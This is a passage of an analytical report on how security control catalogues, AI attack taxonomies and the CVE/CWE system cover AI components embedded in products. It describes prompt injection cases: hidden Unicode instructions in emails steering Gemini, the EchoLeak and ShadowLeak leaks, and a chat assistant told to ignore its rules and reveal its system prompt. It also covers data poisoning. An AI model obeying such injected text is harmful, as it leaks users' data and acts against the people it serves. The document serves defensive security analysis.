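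The same advice would be misleading for a language model because, as David C explains, an injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence, with no syntax to distinguish it from data. To a human resources department, the résumé screener in NIST's outline could look like the same product as the CV-scoring tool in David C's example, and a supplier could replace the screener's statistical model with a language model in an update. The predictive overlay would then no longer fit, even though the product would have the same name and still produce a score.

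#### The controls still waiting

The 48 controls that NIST has named but not tailored include several of those whose assumptions fail most clearly for AI, such as input validation (SI-10), integrity checks (SI-07), change control (CM-03), output filtering (SI-15) and provenance (SR-04), which means tracing where a component or its data came from. The list is broad and even includes automatic voltage controls for power equipment.

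Neither list includes SI-02 (flaw remediation), the control for fixing flaws and installing patches. SI-02 would benefit from guidance on handling flaws that retraining can make less frequent but not eliminate.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

MITRE, which also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, produced its own mapping, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), nine months before the NIST outline. *SAFE-AI* identifies 100 controls in SP 800-53 as potentially affected by AI. These controls should be reviewed when a system contains AI, but they don't necessarily fail.

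The method starts from threats, as NIST's does, but also divides the system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the AI platform, the model and the data. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls under each element. Against the loss of a model, for example, it lists access enforcement and least privilege for the environment, and adds separation of duties and logging for the model itself. It also includes interview questions for the assessors who check the controls.

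SAFE-AI defines an "AI-enabled system" broadly enough to include any IT system that uses AI, and it mentions spam filtering as one use. It therefore applies to embedded AI more directly than NIST's use cases do. Unlike the NIST outline, it also describes the risk that remains after an organisation has applied the controls.

That description is badly needed for prompt attacks. Kressel and colleagues classify them as insecure deserialization, a conventional flaw in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data and may run an attacker's code. They assign two controls, denial-of-service protection (SC-05) and input validation (SI-10), and call for rigorous validation of all input. Under residual risk, however, they accept that attackers may exploit unknown flaws in a model's logic even when the input has passed careful validation. The residual risk entry is much closer to the truth. A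 security team that copied only the control numbers into its plan would conclude that input validation is enough to prevent prompt injection.

Kressel and colleagues are more helpful on AI services run by a third party. They treat the controls on such services as typically hybrid, meaning that the provider carries out part of a control and the customer the rest, and they tell the customer to establish exactly who does which part. For the reply drafter, the vendor would protect the model's weights, and the ticketing company would limit what customer data goes into the prompt and who can edit the help articles. Who does which part is the right question to ask about embedded AI, although the customer needs the provider's cooperation to answer it.

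They also give a rule for models that an organisation runs itself. If a model stays unchanged while it handles sensitive information, it can't retain that information. If the model changes afterwards, the organisation should assume that it now contains the information and protect it accordingly. By this rule, the priority predictor is as sensitive as the tickets it was trained on, so a developer who copies it to a poorly protected test server has in effect copied customer data there.

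### The Defense Department's guide

The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) uses a similar mapping. It takes threats largely from ATLAS, sorts them by stage of the AI lifecycle, and recommends controls from CNSSI 1253, the instruction for selecting SP 800-53 controls for national security systems. System owners decide which recommendations are appropriate and feasible.

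The guide's advice on authorisation, the formal decision that a system may operate, is its most relevant part for embedded AI because the department treats a model as part of a larger system. A model doesn't need its own authorisation, but the infrastructure that hosts it does. The team adds an assessment of the model to the hosting system's file, including the model's origin, training background, and scan and test results.

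According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation. The security team still has to check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new authorisation decision. This seems sensible for a spam filter. For an agent that can pay refunds, a new decision depends on whether somebody recognises that ability as a change in risk, which is ultimately up to the official who authorises the system.

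The department's advice on repeat checks is more concrete than NIST's. It recommends vulnerability and code scans whenever a team adds a model, and retesting the model after fixing a flaw in the underlying servers or applications, in case the fix has affected the model. It also recommends that system owners review the system's outputs at least at every reauthorisation and consider whether they call for a different impact level. Kressel and colleagues, by contrast, leave the step that sets the impact level largely unchanged. The department has the better argument on this point, because an assistant that draws on many mailboxes can produce a summary more sensitive than any single message.

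The guide doesn't apply retroactively to existing systems, but DoD tells organisations to use it in their annual control reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade a system.

### The Cyber AI Profile

A second NIST project applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as limiting access to authorised users, and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; IR 8596), the project's preliminary draft, has three focus areas: securing AI components, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

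The draft clearly covers embedded AI. Mondaq notes that the draft doesn't define "AI" but counts any system that uses AI capabilities as an AI system, including applications that incorporate them. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in each focus area.

For example, a sample row in the May slides covers the outcome that the organisation manages identities and credentials for its users, services and hardware. NIST gives this outcome priority 1 for securing AI, 2 for defence and 1 for resisting attacks. The advice is to give AI systems their own credentials, so that the organisation can trace each action to the system that took it. A proposed addition on agents is to keep passwords and keys in approved vaults, and out of code, prompts and configuration files. For the actual safeguards, the row refers to 14 controls in SP 800-53. The profile can therefore help a team decide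 what to do first, but it doesn't fill any gaps in those controls.

Reviewers wanted more on agents, and in May NIST was considering whether to add a separate section, cover agents under every outcome, or cover them only where they matter most. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). Participants in a January workshop also raised the need for a consistent AI taxonomy (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, 2026). Pillitteri had expected the next version in summer 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments".

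Incident response needs similar work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST thinks response procedures for conventional software may be incomplete for AI, and that it plans to update SP 800-61, its incident-response guide. One reason is that a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output. A response team that looks only for signs of an intruder might miss such an incident.

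### ISO standards

Many companies follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for running an information security programme, and use ISO/IEC 27002 as the guide to its controls. ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer standard for managing AI. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, compares each of its recommended controls with these standards.

The contributors find the same pattern in ISO/IEC 27002 as in SP 800-53, which is that it covers most subjects but lacks the AI detail. For example, it covers logging and monitoring, but not the patterns that would reveal an attack on a model. It covers privileged access, but not the need to allow for unwanted model behaviour when a company decides what an AI component may do. The contributors find no control for limiting how often a user can query a model.

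ISO/IEC 42001 closes only part of the gap. The contributors say it covers human oversight of AI but not oversight by business logic, meaning ordinary code that checks or restricts what a model can do, such as the $200 limit in the ticketing program's payment code. Schneider and colleagues found the same omission in the research literature.

### Controls, assumptions and proposed fixes

| Control | What it assumes | What it misses in an AI component | Who has proposed a fix |
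|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Each user or program acts on its own authority | A model that acts on a stranger's text with the company's permissions | NIST extends it to models and pipelines; David C would lower the model's privileges to those of the text's author |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | The organisation can record every part | Weights on a vendor's machines | NIST adds models and data pipelines, but has no answer for hidden weights |
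| CM-04, impact analyses | The organisation knows of a change in advance | A vendor's unannounced model change | NIST adds model behaviour to the analysis; advance notice depends on the contract |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Flaws match entries on a list | Poisoning, and attacks that succeed only sometimes | NIST and DoD call for new scans after model changes |
| SI-02, flaw remediation | A fix removes the flaw | Flaws that retraining only makes rarer | Kressel and colleagues describe the remaining risk; the NIST outline omits the control |
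| SI-03(08), unauthorised commands | Commands look different from data | Instructions in ordinary prose | Nobody yet for language models; the text from NIST suits predictive AI |
| SI-07, integrity checks | Harm needs an unauthorised change | Poisoned data that arrives through approved channels | Kressel and colleagues add checks on where data came from; NIST lists provenance for later |
| SI-10, input validation | Software can recognise harmful input | Prompt injection | Kressel and colleagues assign it to prompt attacks but accept that some will get through |
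| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | The organisation controls the exit points | Data that leaves through a supplier's service | NIST adds tests for extraction of training data |
| Incident response (SP 800-61) | An incident involves an attack or a breach | Harm from a wrong output with no intruder | NIST plans an update, as MeriTalk reports |
| ISO/IEC 27002, monitoring | Staff know what an attack looks like | Patterns specific to attacks on models | OWASP AI Exchange |

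## Do AI-specific taxonomies and control lists fill the gap?

A security team that finds SP 800-53 too general for its AI components can turn to AI-specific lists. These describe attacks in much more detail than a general catalogue, and some recommend defences. They are less useful to a company with one AI feature in an ordinary product, because the company usually has to work out for itself which entries apply to that feature.

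### What the main taxonomies sort

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues first separate attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI, then sort each group by the attacker's goal. In the index of the 2025 edition, both groups have headings for availability, integrity, privacy and the supply chain. Generative AI also has a heading for misuse, which covers getting a model to do something its operator has forbidden. Each attack has a number, and the same attack can appear under several headings. In a presentation on that edition, Vassilev said the index should make it easier to build compliance-checking products, among other things.

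The taxonomy deliberately excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, and includes no guidance on how much risk to accept. In 2025 it covered agents in less than a page. The November 2026 draft adds a separate index for agents but, according to NIST, keeps the same sorting principles.

The top level of MITRE's ATLAS consists of tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance. Each tactic has techniques for achieving that aim, and some techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE took this structure from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, so many security teams already know how to read it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in October 2025.

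In that release MITRE also began grading the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A company with little time can start with the realized techniques, although a technique only gets that grade if somebody noticed and reported an incident. MITRE (2026) has since worked on scripts for defenders to rehearse attacks, and the first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

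OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the ten worst web application flaws, publishes similar top-ten lists for language model applications and for agents. The lists cover only the most important risks, so they are short and easy to use, but they mix different kinds of entries. The language model list, for example, includes an attack (prompt injection), a design mistake (insecure output handling) and a consequence (disclosure of sensitive information). EchoLeak involved all three, so a company that files each incident under one entry would have to choose arbitrarily.

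Cisco, the networking company, has tried to combine all of this. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, which it divides into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It adds 25 categories of harmful content, 22 supply chain threats and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The harmful content categories make this list much broader than the others, because it covers hate speech, profanity and unauthorised medical advice as well as security threats such as stolen credentials.

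### One attack, several places

Indirect prompt injection, the attack behind EchoLeak, appears in all of these taxonomies, but not under one name or at one level.

| Taxonomy | Name | Level | Where it belongs | Some neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 edition | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | An attack with its own entry | Availability, integrity and privacy | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning |
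| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Sub-technique of LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | Direct injection |
| OWASP, language models | Prompt Injection | One form of a listed risk | First of ten | Insecure output handling |
| OWASP, agents | Agent goal hijacking | One cause of a listed risk | One of ten | Tool misuse, memory and context poisoning |
| Cisco | Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2) | Technique with three subtechniques | Goal Hijacking | Direct injection, goal manipulation |

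The ATLAS tactic in the table comes from insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS catalogue that also marks prompt injection as realized. CrowdStrike, a security company, reports that prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2025 list for language models.

NIST's index lists prompt injection three times because it can interrupt a service, corrupt its output or leak data. This helps readers work out the possible harm, but anyone counting attacks by heading would count it three times. MITRE's ATLAS treats injection as one step in an attack and lists what the attacker does next as a separate technique. Its *LLM Prompt Injection* entry notes that the injection can be the attacker's first foothold in a system.

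Cisco assigns each technique to a single objective, though Chang and colleagues accept that techniques often serve several. Few attackers want to hijack a model's goal for its own sake, so the goal hijacking category is a poor guide to what a targeted company might lose.

The category boundaries also differ between taxonomies. MITRE's *Indirect* entry covers "text or multimedia" that a model takes in from databases or websites. If a customer hides an instruction in a screenshot attached to a support email, this is an indirect injection in ATLAS. In Cisco's taxonomy, it could be either an indirect injection or an "Image-Text Injection", which belongs to a different technique. Two companies that classify incidents by different taxonomies therefore can't simply add up their totals.

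Even within Cisco's own report, the same identifier can have two names. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one place and "Persistence" in another. A tool that exchanges only the identifiers can't resolve these differences the way a person reading the report can.

CrowdStrike's own scheme deals with part of this problem by giving each injection two codes, one for the channel the text arrives through and one for how the attacker words it. A polite request in an email and the same request on a web page would share a wording code but have different channel codes. Both codes still describe the attack rather than the product.

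The mismatch matters less for choosing defences than the table might suggest, because a team that started from any of the five entries would soon realise that text from outside can steer its model. It matters more for comparing test results, sharing incident reports and building automated tools, which are the uses NIST had in mind for its index.

### RAND starts from the parts of the system

Alhajjar and colleagues at RAND sort vulnerabilities instead of attacks. They break a generative AI system into its parts, including the training data, the tokenisation step that cuts text into pieces, the layers of the model and the interfaces that users reach, and examine where and how vulnerabilities arise in each. They identify 31 classes, most of which differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they come from training and data rather than mistakes in the code.

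An attack taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection as something an attacker does, while RAND's approach directs the team to the places that make it possible: the context window (all the text the model receives at once), the retrieval pipeline, and the boundary between the prompt and everything else. A company can shorten such a list more easily than any of the attack taxonomies, because it can compare the list with a diagram of its own product and cross out the parts it doesn't have. For example, it can skip the weaknesses of retrieval for a feature that retrieves no documents.

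In their RAND report, Alhajjar and colleagues find the greatest overall risk in training data, because tampering there can persist through many deployments. They also describe the interfaces that handle user input as major points of exposure. Public incidents such as EchoLeak point more towards the interfaces, but they are weak evidence against the report's ranking, because a company may never notice that somebody poisoned its model.

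The ranking is also of limited use to a company that rents its model. The ticketing company can't inspect or clean the training data behind the reply drafter. RAND recommends prioritizing controls on training data, context windows and retrieval systems, but the company can influence only the last two for the drafter. The company controls the priority predictor's training data, but RAND's study concerns generative AI, so the 31 classes don't directly cover that component.

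Alhajjar and colleagues advise organisations to treat some of these vulnerabilities as structural risks. A new version of the model may not fix them, so the organisation has to contain them with design restrictions and monitoring. They also recommend security tests that repeat and vary attacks to account for chance, and better tools for detecting exploitation, since many routes of attack are hard to see with existing ones.

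A proof announced by NIST (2026) supports this advice. It extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and shows that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST concludes that organisations should keep monitoring and updating their AI systems. The proof doesn't give the success rate of the remaining attacks, so it doesn't distinguish a drafter that fails once in a million emails from one that fails once in ten, though a company would treat them very differently.

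### Lists of controls for AI

A team that can name an attack still needs to know how to defend against it. ATLAS lists 26 mitigations, but indirect injection isn't linked to D3FEND, MITRE's main catalogue of defences. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through the things both involve, such as files or network traffic. Its pages for indirect injection and for MITRE's *Direct* form of injection list none of these yet and include a request for contributions.

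Other organisations have started from the controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It builds on the association's older matrix for cloud services. Each control is labelled with the system layer it protects, the lifecycle stage it belongs to, the threats it addresses and who is responsible for it, such as the model provider or the application provider.

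The responsibility label is the most helpful one for embedded AI. The ticketing company is the application provider for the reply drafter, so it can set aside the controls that only the model's vendor could carry out, though the remaining list would still be long. The labels also don't distinguish a drafter whose text an employee checks from an agent that pays refunds unsupervised.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, which was still in development in 2025, lists requirements that a tester can check. Like OWASP's older standard for web applications, it has three levels, with stricter requirements for riskier applications. The standard is closer to a baseline than anything in the attack taxonomies, but companies have to choose the level themselves.

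ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, became a draft international standard in 2025. It offers guidance to organisations that develop or use AI. Such guidance can help a team understand a threat, but an auditor can't certify a product against it.

### Do the studies of gaps hold up?

Several groups have tried to measure how much the existing frameworks leave out. The most elaborate attempt is by Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*. They examined three governance frameworks:

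- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that is separate from the process for choosing SP 800-53 controls.
- The AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.
- The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment list from the European Commission's expert group.

Five researchers read each text line by line and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They recorded 136 concerns and gave each a likelihood from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. The risk score combines the two. If the researchers multiply them, as is usual, a likely (4) and critical (3) concern would score 12 out of a possible 20. A framework's Risk Severity Index is the average score of its concerns.

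The headline result is the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage. Madhavan and colleagues write that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, and they give figures of 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. But the metric is the share of all concerns that were rated high or extremely high. Calculating it doesn't involve checking whether a framework addresses a risk. If the researchers found only one concern with a framework and rated it high, the gap would be 100%.

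The published percentages also don't match the published counts:

| Framework | Concerns | Average risk score | Published gap | Rated high or above, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 10.54 | 69.23% | 49 of 78, or 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 75.00% | 17 of 28, or 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 80.00% | 19 of 30, or 63.3% |

The three frameworks are practically the same by the counts. The percentages might differ from the counts because they use numerical cut-offs, while the counts use a risk matrix. The paper, which is labelled as work in progress, shows other signs of being unfinished. The summary table swaps the figures for ALTAI and the AI RMF, and the discussion gives the AI RMF a gap of 56.41%.

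The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of a framework's total risk that comes from one root cause, such as ambiguous wording. Because the shares add up to 1, their average is always 1 divided by the number of root causes. Madhavan and colleagues report an average of 0.33 for ALTAI, whose concerns have three root causes, and 0.25 for the other two frameworks, whose concerns have four. They treat ALTAI's higher score as a sign of concentrated weakness, but it reflects only the smaller number of root causes.

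The Attack Vector Potential Index combines each root cause's share of the concerns with its share of the risk. Madhavan and colleagues conclude that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack because its value is 0.51, compared with 0.29 for the AI RMF and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit. Squaring each root cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces all three values from the counts alone. For ALTAI, whose root causes have 19, 5 and 4 concerns, the sum is (19² + 5² + 4²) / 28², or 0.51. The index therefore measures how far the concerns cluster under one cause rather than how many ways an attacker could get in.

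The researchers' observations are more useful than their metrics. Of the 136 concerns, 60 are processes that a framework doesn't define well enough to carry out securely. The AI RMF, for example, refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. This may be intentional, since *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the AI RMF's expectations as outcome-oriented by design, so that organisations can adapt their controls to their sector. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three frameworks was intended as a security standard, but they rightly object to companies using them as one.

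The result depends almost entirely on the researchers' own list, since they decided what counted as a concern and how serious it was. The coders agreed closely (0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but people with the same training can agree and still miss things. Four outside experts checked only a selection of the concerns, in surveys that took about 65 minutes on average. A longer text also has more sentences to object to, so having 78 concerns doesn't make the AI RMF worse than ALTAI, which has 28.

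Cisco's comparison has a more obvious conflict of interest. Chang and colleagues rate ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists, guidelines from AI companies and Cisco's own framework on seven dimensions. Only Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS gets one "Yes", and NIST's taxonomy gets one for its coverage of the lifecycle. The dimensions largely repeat the design principles of Cisco's framework, such as multi-agent coordination and the combination of attacks with harmful content. A framework that covers only attacks can't score well on content safety. Chang and colleagues also give no rule for telling "Partial" from "Yes".

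Cisco's December 2025 report gives ATLAS a "No" for agents and tools, which looks doubtful because MITRE had added techniques in October on poisoning an agent's context and modifying its configuration. These may not fully cover systems with several agents, but "Partial" would have been fairer.

The comparison also has no row for controls, although Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for not prescribing any and find OWASP's lists hard to turn into mitigating controls. Elsewhere in the report, they concede that their own first release doesn't comprehensively match its objectives to controls. That admission is more credible than the row of "Yes" ratings because it goes against Cisco's interest.

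*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (October 2026) follows the same pattern. It compares existing approaches on eight dimensions, then proposes its own rule system, aligned with ATLAS. Its central criticism is that neither the AI RMF nor the NCSC's machine learning principles define a way for a machine to turn evidence about a system into a reproducible security result. The writers have an interest in saying so, but readers can check the claim by looking for such a method in the two documents, which they couldn't do with a score.

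In its paper for defenders, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) attributes several gaps to the frameworks' origins in traditional software security. CoSAI isn't a fully independent source either, because its founding sponsors include Cisco and several companies that sell AI models. Agreement between Cisco and CoSAI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated organizations would be. However, CoSAI's explanation does fit how specific controls fail, such as input validation for a language model, and that evidence doesn't depend on who points it out.

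### Which entries apply to the reply drafter?

Cisco's taxonomy is the most detailed, so it should give the ticketing company the most help with its reply drafter. The company could sort a few of the entries like this:

| Cisco's entry | Does it apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2) | Yes | Strangers write the emails that the model reads |
| Knowledge base poisoning (AISubtech-6.1.1) | Yes | The model draws on articles that employees can edit |
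| Language model data leakage (AISubtech-8.2.2) | Perhaps | Whether the drafter can fetch other customers' records |
| Memory injection (AISubtech-5.1.1) | Probably not | Whether the drafter keeps anything from one ticket to the next |
| Tool exploitation (AITech-12.1) | No | The drafter can't issue refunds or change records |
| Weight reconstruction (AISubtech-10.1.2) | Mainly the vendor's problem | The weights are on the vendor's machines |

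The left-hand column comes from the taxonomy. The right-hand column comes from knowledge of the product, and the taxonomy has no place to record it. Chang and colleagues tell organisations to match techniques to their architecture, and mention systems that retrieve documents and agents that use tools as examples, but they leave the matching to the reader. One question they suggest asking is how to map the attack surface of one's own deployment, which is what the ticketing company hoped the taxonomy would help with.

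Even the distinction between direct and indirect injection depends on the product. MITRE defines a direct injection as one from a user of the model. The drafter's user is the support worker, so a malicious line in a customer's email is an indirect injection. If the company puts the same model behind a chat window on its website, the customer becomes the user, and the same line from the same customer becomes a direct injection.

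An entry that applies to two features can also matter much more for one of them. Indirect prompt injection applies to both the drafter and the refund agent. A successful attack on the drafter produces a bad draft, which an attentive employee will probably catch, but the same attack on the agent may lose the company $200 before anyone looks. The company can learn from NIST's headings that availability, integrity and privacy could all suffer, but not how much, because that depends on what the surrounding software does with the output.

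The lists can still help the ticketing company. An employee who knows the program well could go through Cisco's 40 techniques in an afternoon and would probably find a few risks that nobody had considered. But the result would describe the program only as it was that afternoon. If the company decides next month to let the drafter send routine replies without a human check, it will have to go through the taxonomies again, even though none of their entries will have changed.

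## How are flaws in AI components recorded, typed and scored?

The attack taxonomies describe what could go wrong with AI components in general. A security team also needs to know about specific flaws in the products it runs, and it gets most of this information from three linked systems. A CVE number identifies a vulnerability, a CWE type classifies the weakness behind it, and a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score rates its severity from 0 to 10. Scanners and patching schedules depend on these records, so a team can easily overlook an unrecorded flaw.

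A flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, received a CVE record, a CWE type and a CVSS score in November 2026. REMS has a chat assistant, and a logged-in user could tell it to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that apply to every conversation. The record, CVE-2026-126767, appears in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The security company VulnCheck reserved the CVE number on 11 November and published the record less than ten minutes later, with the type CWE-1427 and a CVSS score of 4.3. The flaw had been public since 20 September. CVE, CWE and CVSS are all older than language models, and none quite fits this flaw.

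### Which flaws get a CVE number?

CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers. Many are vendors, which do so for their own products, and others are security companies such as VulnCheck. A vendor with this role is usually the first to decide whether a flaw in its product qualifies for a CVE number.

The CVE programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE numbers. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which publishes models, makes a similar argument about model extraction. It holds that the model is working normally and that the weakness is in the application, which allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail.

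NVIDIA has an interest in keeping CVE numbers off models, but it is right about extraction, because an application's developer can limit queries without changing the weights. Poisoning is a harder case. If somebody tampers with a model that a hundred products use, each developer can limit the damage, but the fault stays in the shared weights. All the developers could learn of it at once from one record for that version of the model.

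The REMS flaw is in an application with version numbers, so VulnCheck could list every version up to 1.0.0 as affected. Customers can check which version they have, but the record doesn't name a fixed one. A hosted service often has no version for customers to check or update. OpenAI (2025) therefore assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Under that policy, a flaw like ShadowLeak, the leak through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, would normally get no number. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though customers had nothing to install, so the public records of two very similar leaks can differ considerably.

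OpenAI's rule has a practical justification. Customers use CVE records mainly to learn what to update, and there are already many records. SC Media (2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs between January and 18 September 2026, with about 96,000 projected for the year. But a company that used a flawed assistant for four months also has to find out what the assistant could have leaked in that time, even if the vendor has since fixed it. A record with start and end dates instead of version numbers would be enough for that.

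OpenAI also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), but the policy covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. Prompt injection can fit both descriptions. For example, a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email and leaks confidential mail is both breaking its rules and compromising confidentiality. VulnCheck treated the REMS flaw as a vulnerability, but OpenAI could plausibly call the same behaviour in ChatGPT a jailbreak.

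### Google and FireTail disagree about invisible text

Google and the security company FireTail disagreed in 2025 over whether a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini was a security bug. Viktor Markopoulos, a FireTail researcher, found that Gemini would follow instructions written in Unicode characters that don't appear on screen. An attacker could hide these instructions in an email or calendar invitation, and the recipient would see only the harmless text. Markopoulos reported this to Google in September. Google replied that it was not a security bug, because an attacker could exploit it only through social engineering, which means deceiving a person into doing something harmful.

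Google's position is reasonable for many false answers, since a misreported meeting does no harm unless someone believes the report. Markopoulos objected that the victim can't see the instructions and Gemini reads mail and calendar entries on the user's behalf. He also found that the same attack failed against ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

Markopoulos has the better argument. Training can teach employees to distrust a suspicious email, but not to notice characters that their screens don't show. A developer can also strip these characters with a few lines of code, so the flaw has a definite fix, unlike most prompt injection. Google's reasoning would be more convincing for an injection in plain, visible English.

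### What the AI entries in CWE cover

In April 2026, MITRE added a collection called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* to CWE. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Thirteen are ordinary flaws that also occur in software without AI, such as missing authorisation. *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists the other four.

| Entry | Weakness | Possible case in the ticketing program |
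|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system doesn't detect or handle inputs that somebody altered to fool it | A customer's wording pushes up the urgency score |
| CWE-1426 | The product doesn't properly check a generative component's output | The agent's refund goes to the payment code unchecked |
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside text from the developer's instructions | The reply drafter obeys a line in a customer's email |
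| CWE-1434 | Model settings produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Somebody sets the drafter to write more randomly |

None of the four types covers poisoned training data, so a company that discovered poisoning in its priority predictor would have to choose a more general type.

The high share of ordinary flaws is realistic. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) puts some of the CVEs in its sample in a "Non-AI" category, alongside "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI". MITRE also lists "excessive agency", a common phrase for an AI component with too much power, as another name for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. If the refund agent could read every customer's orders, CWE-250 would describe the problem without mentioning AI.

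#### CWE-1427: building prompts from outside text

MITRE's *CWE-1427* is the entry closest to prompt injection. MITRE classifies it under command injection and illustrates it with a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker can add instructions after one of the numbers, so the fix is a pattern check that accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits.

No such pattern exists for the free text that the reply drafter receives. MITRE still rates cleaning the input as highly effective in general, but writes in the same entry that a model often has no way to distinguish the malicious part of a prompt from the rest. David C's comparison with databases supports the second statement.

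In MITRE's other, more useful example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its prompt and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE first suggests telling the model to refuse such requests, then recommends leaving secrets out of the prompt, since anything a model receives could end up in its output.

The entry is least clear about indirect injection. MITRE tells analysts they might need a different type when a prompt includes third-party text that the product shouldn't have trusted, but it doesn't name that type. An analyst classifying a flaw like EchoLeak would therefore get little help from the entry most obviously meant for prompt injection.

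#### CWE-1426: unchecked output

MITRE discourages analysts from assigning *CWE-1426* to real vulnerabilities, partly because they often misinterpret it, and recommends CWE-77, command injection, for most prompt injection. That recommendation dates from July 2024, four months before MITRE published CWE-1427, and was still in the CWE-1426 entry in April 2025. An analyst could therefore find support for either CWE-77 or CWE-1427 on MITRE's pages.

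The entry's security advice is better than its place in the list suggests. MITRE writes that nobody can trust a generative component's output, so the component should run without special privileges. David C gives similar advice.

#### CWE-1434: risky settings

MITRE's *CWE-1434* covers settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In MITRE's example, a coding assistant with a high temperature suggests a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who expects this can publish malicious code under the same name and wait for a programmer to install it. MITRE recommends a lower temperature and a separate check that the package is real and comes from a trusted source.

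Unlike most CWE entries, this one defines a flaw by how often something goes wrong. But MITRE requires only that the error rate be "unacceptably high" and sets no threshold, so two companies could reasonably disagree about the same setting. As of September 2025, MITRE knew of no clear example among published CVEs. It suggests that researchers may report the resulting damage rather than the setting, or may be unable to see a product's settings from outside.

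#### The working group and CWE 5.0

People from the CVE and CWE communities set up the AI Working Group to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI, according to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*. The group wrote CWE-1426 in June and July 2024 and chose to publish it quickly and improve it later. In the notes to the April 2026 collection, MITRE wrote that it was still hard to separate common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. The term "prompt injection", for example, describes what an attacker does but does not identify the mistake that made the attack possible.

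CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026. It added 16 weaknesses, for a total of 956, but most of the changes concern the format. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes several that could help with AI:

- MITRE can link a weakness, a fix or a detection method to a stage of AI development. CWE-1434, for example, now mentions fine-tuning.
- An entry can state its "dimensions", such as the behaviour, resource or technology it concerns.
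- A new relationship called "Overlaps" marks entries that cover some of the same ground.

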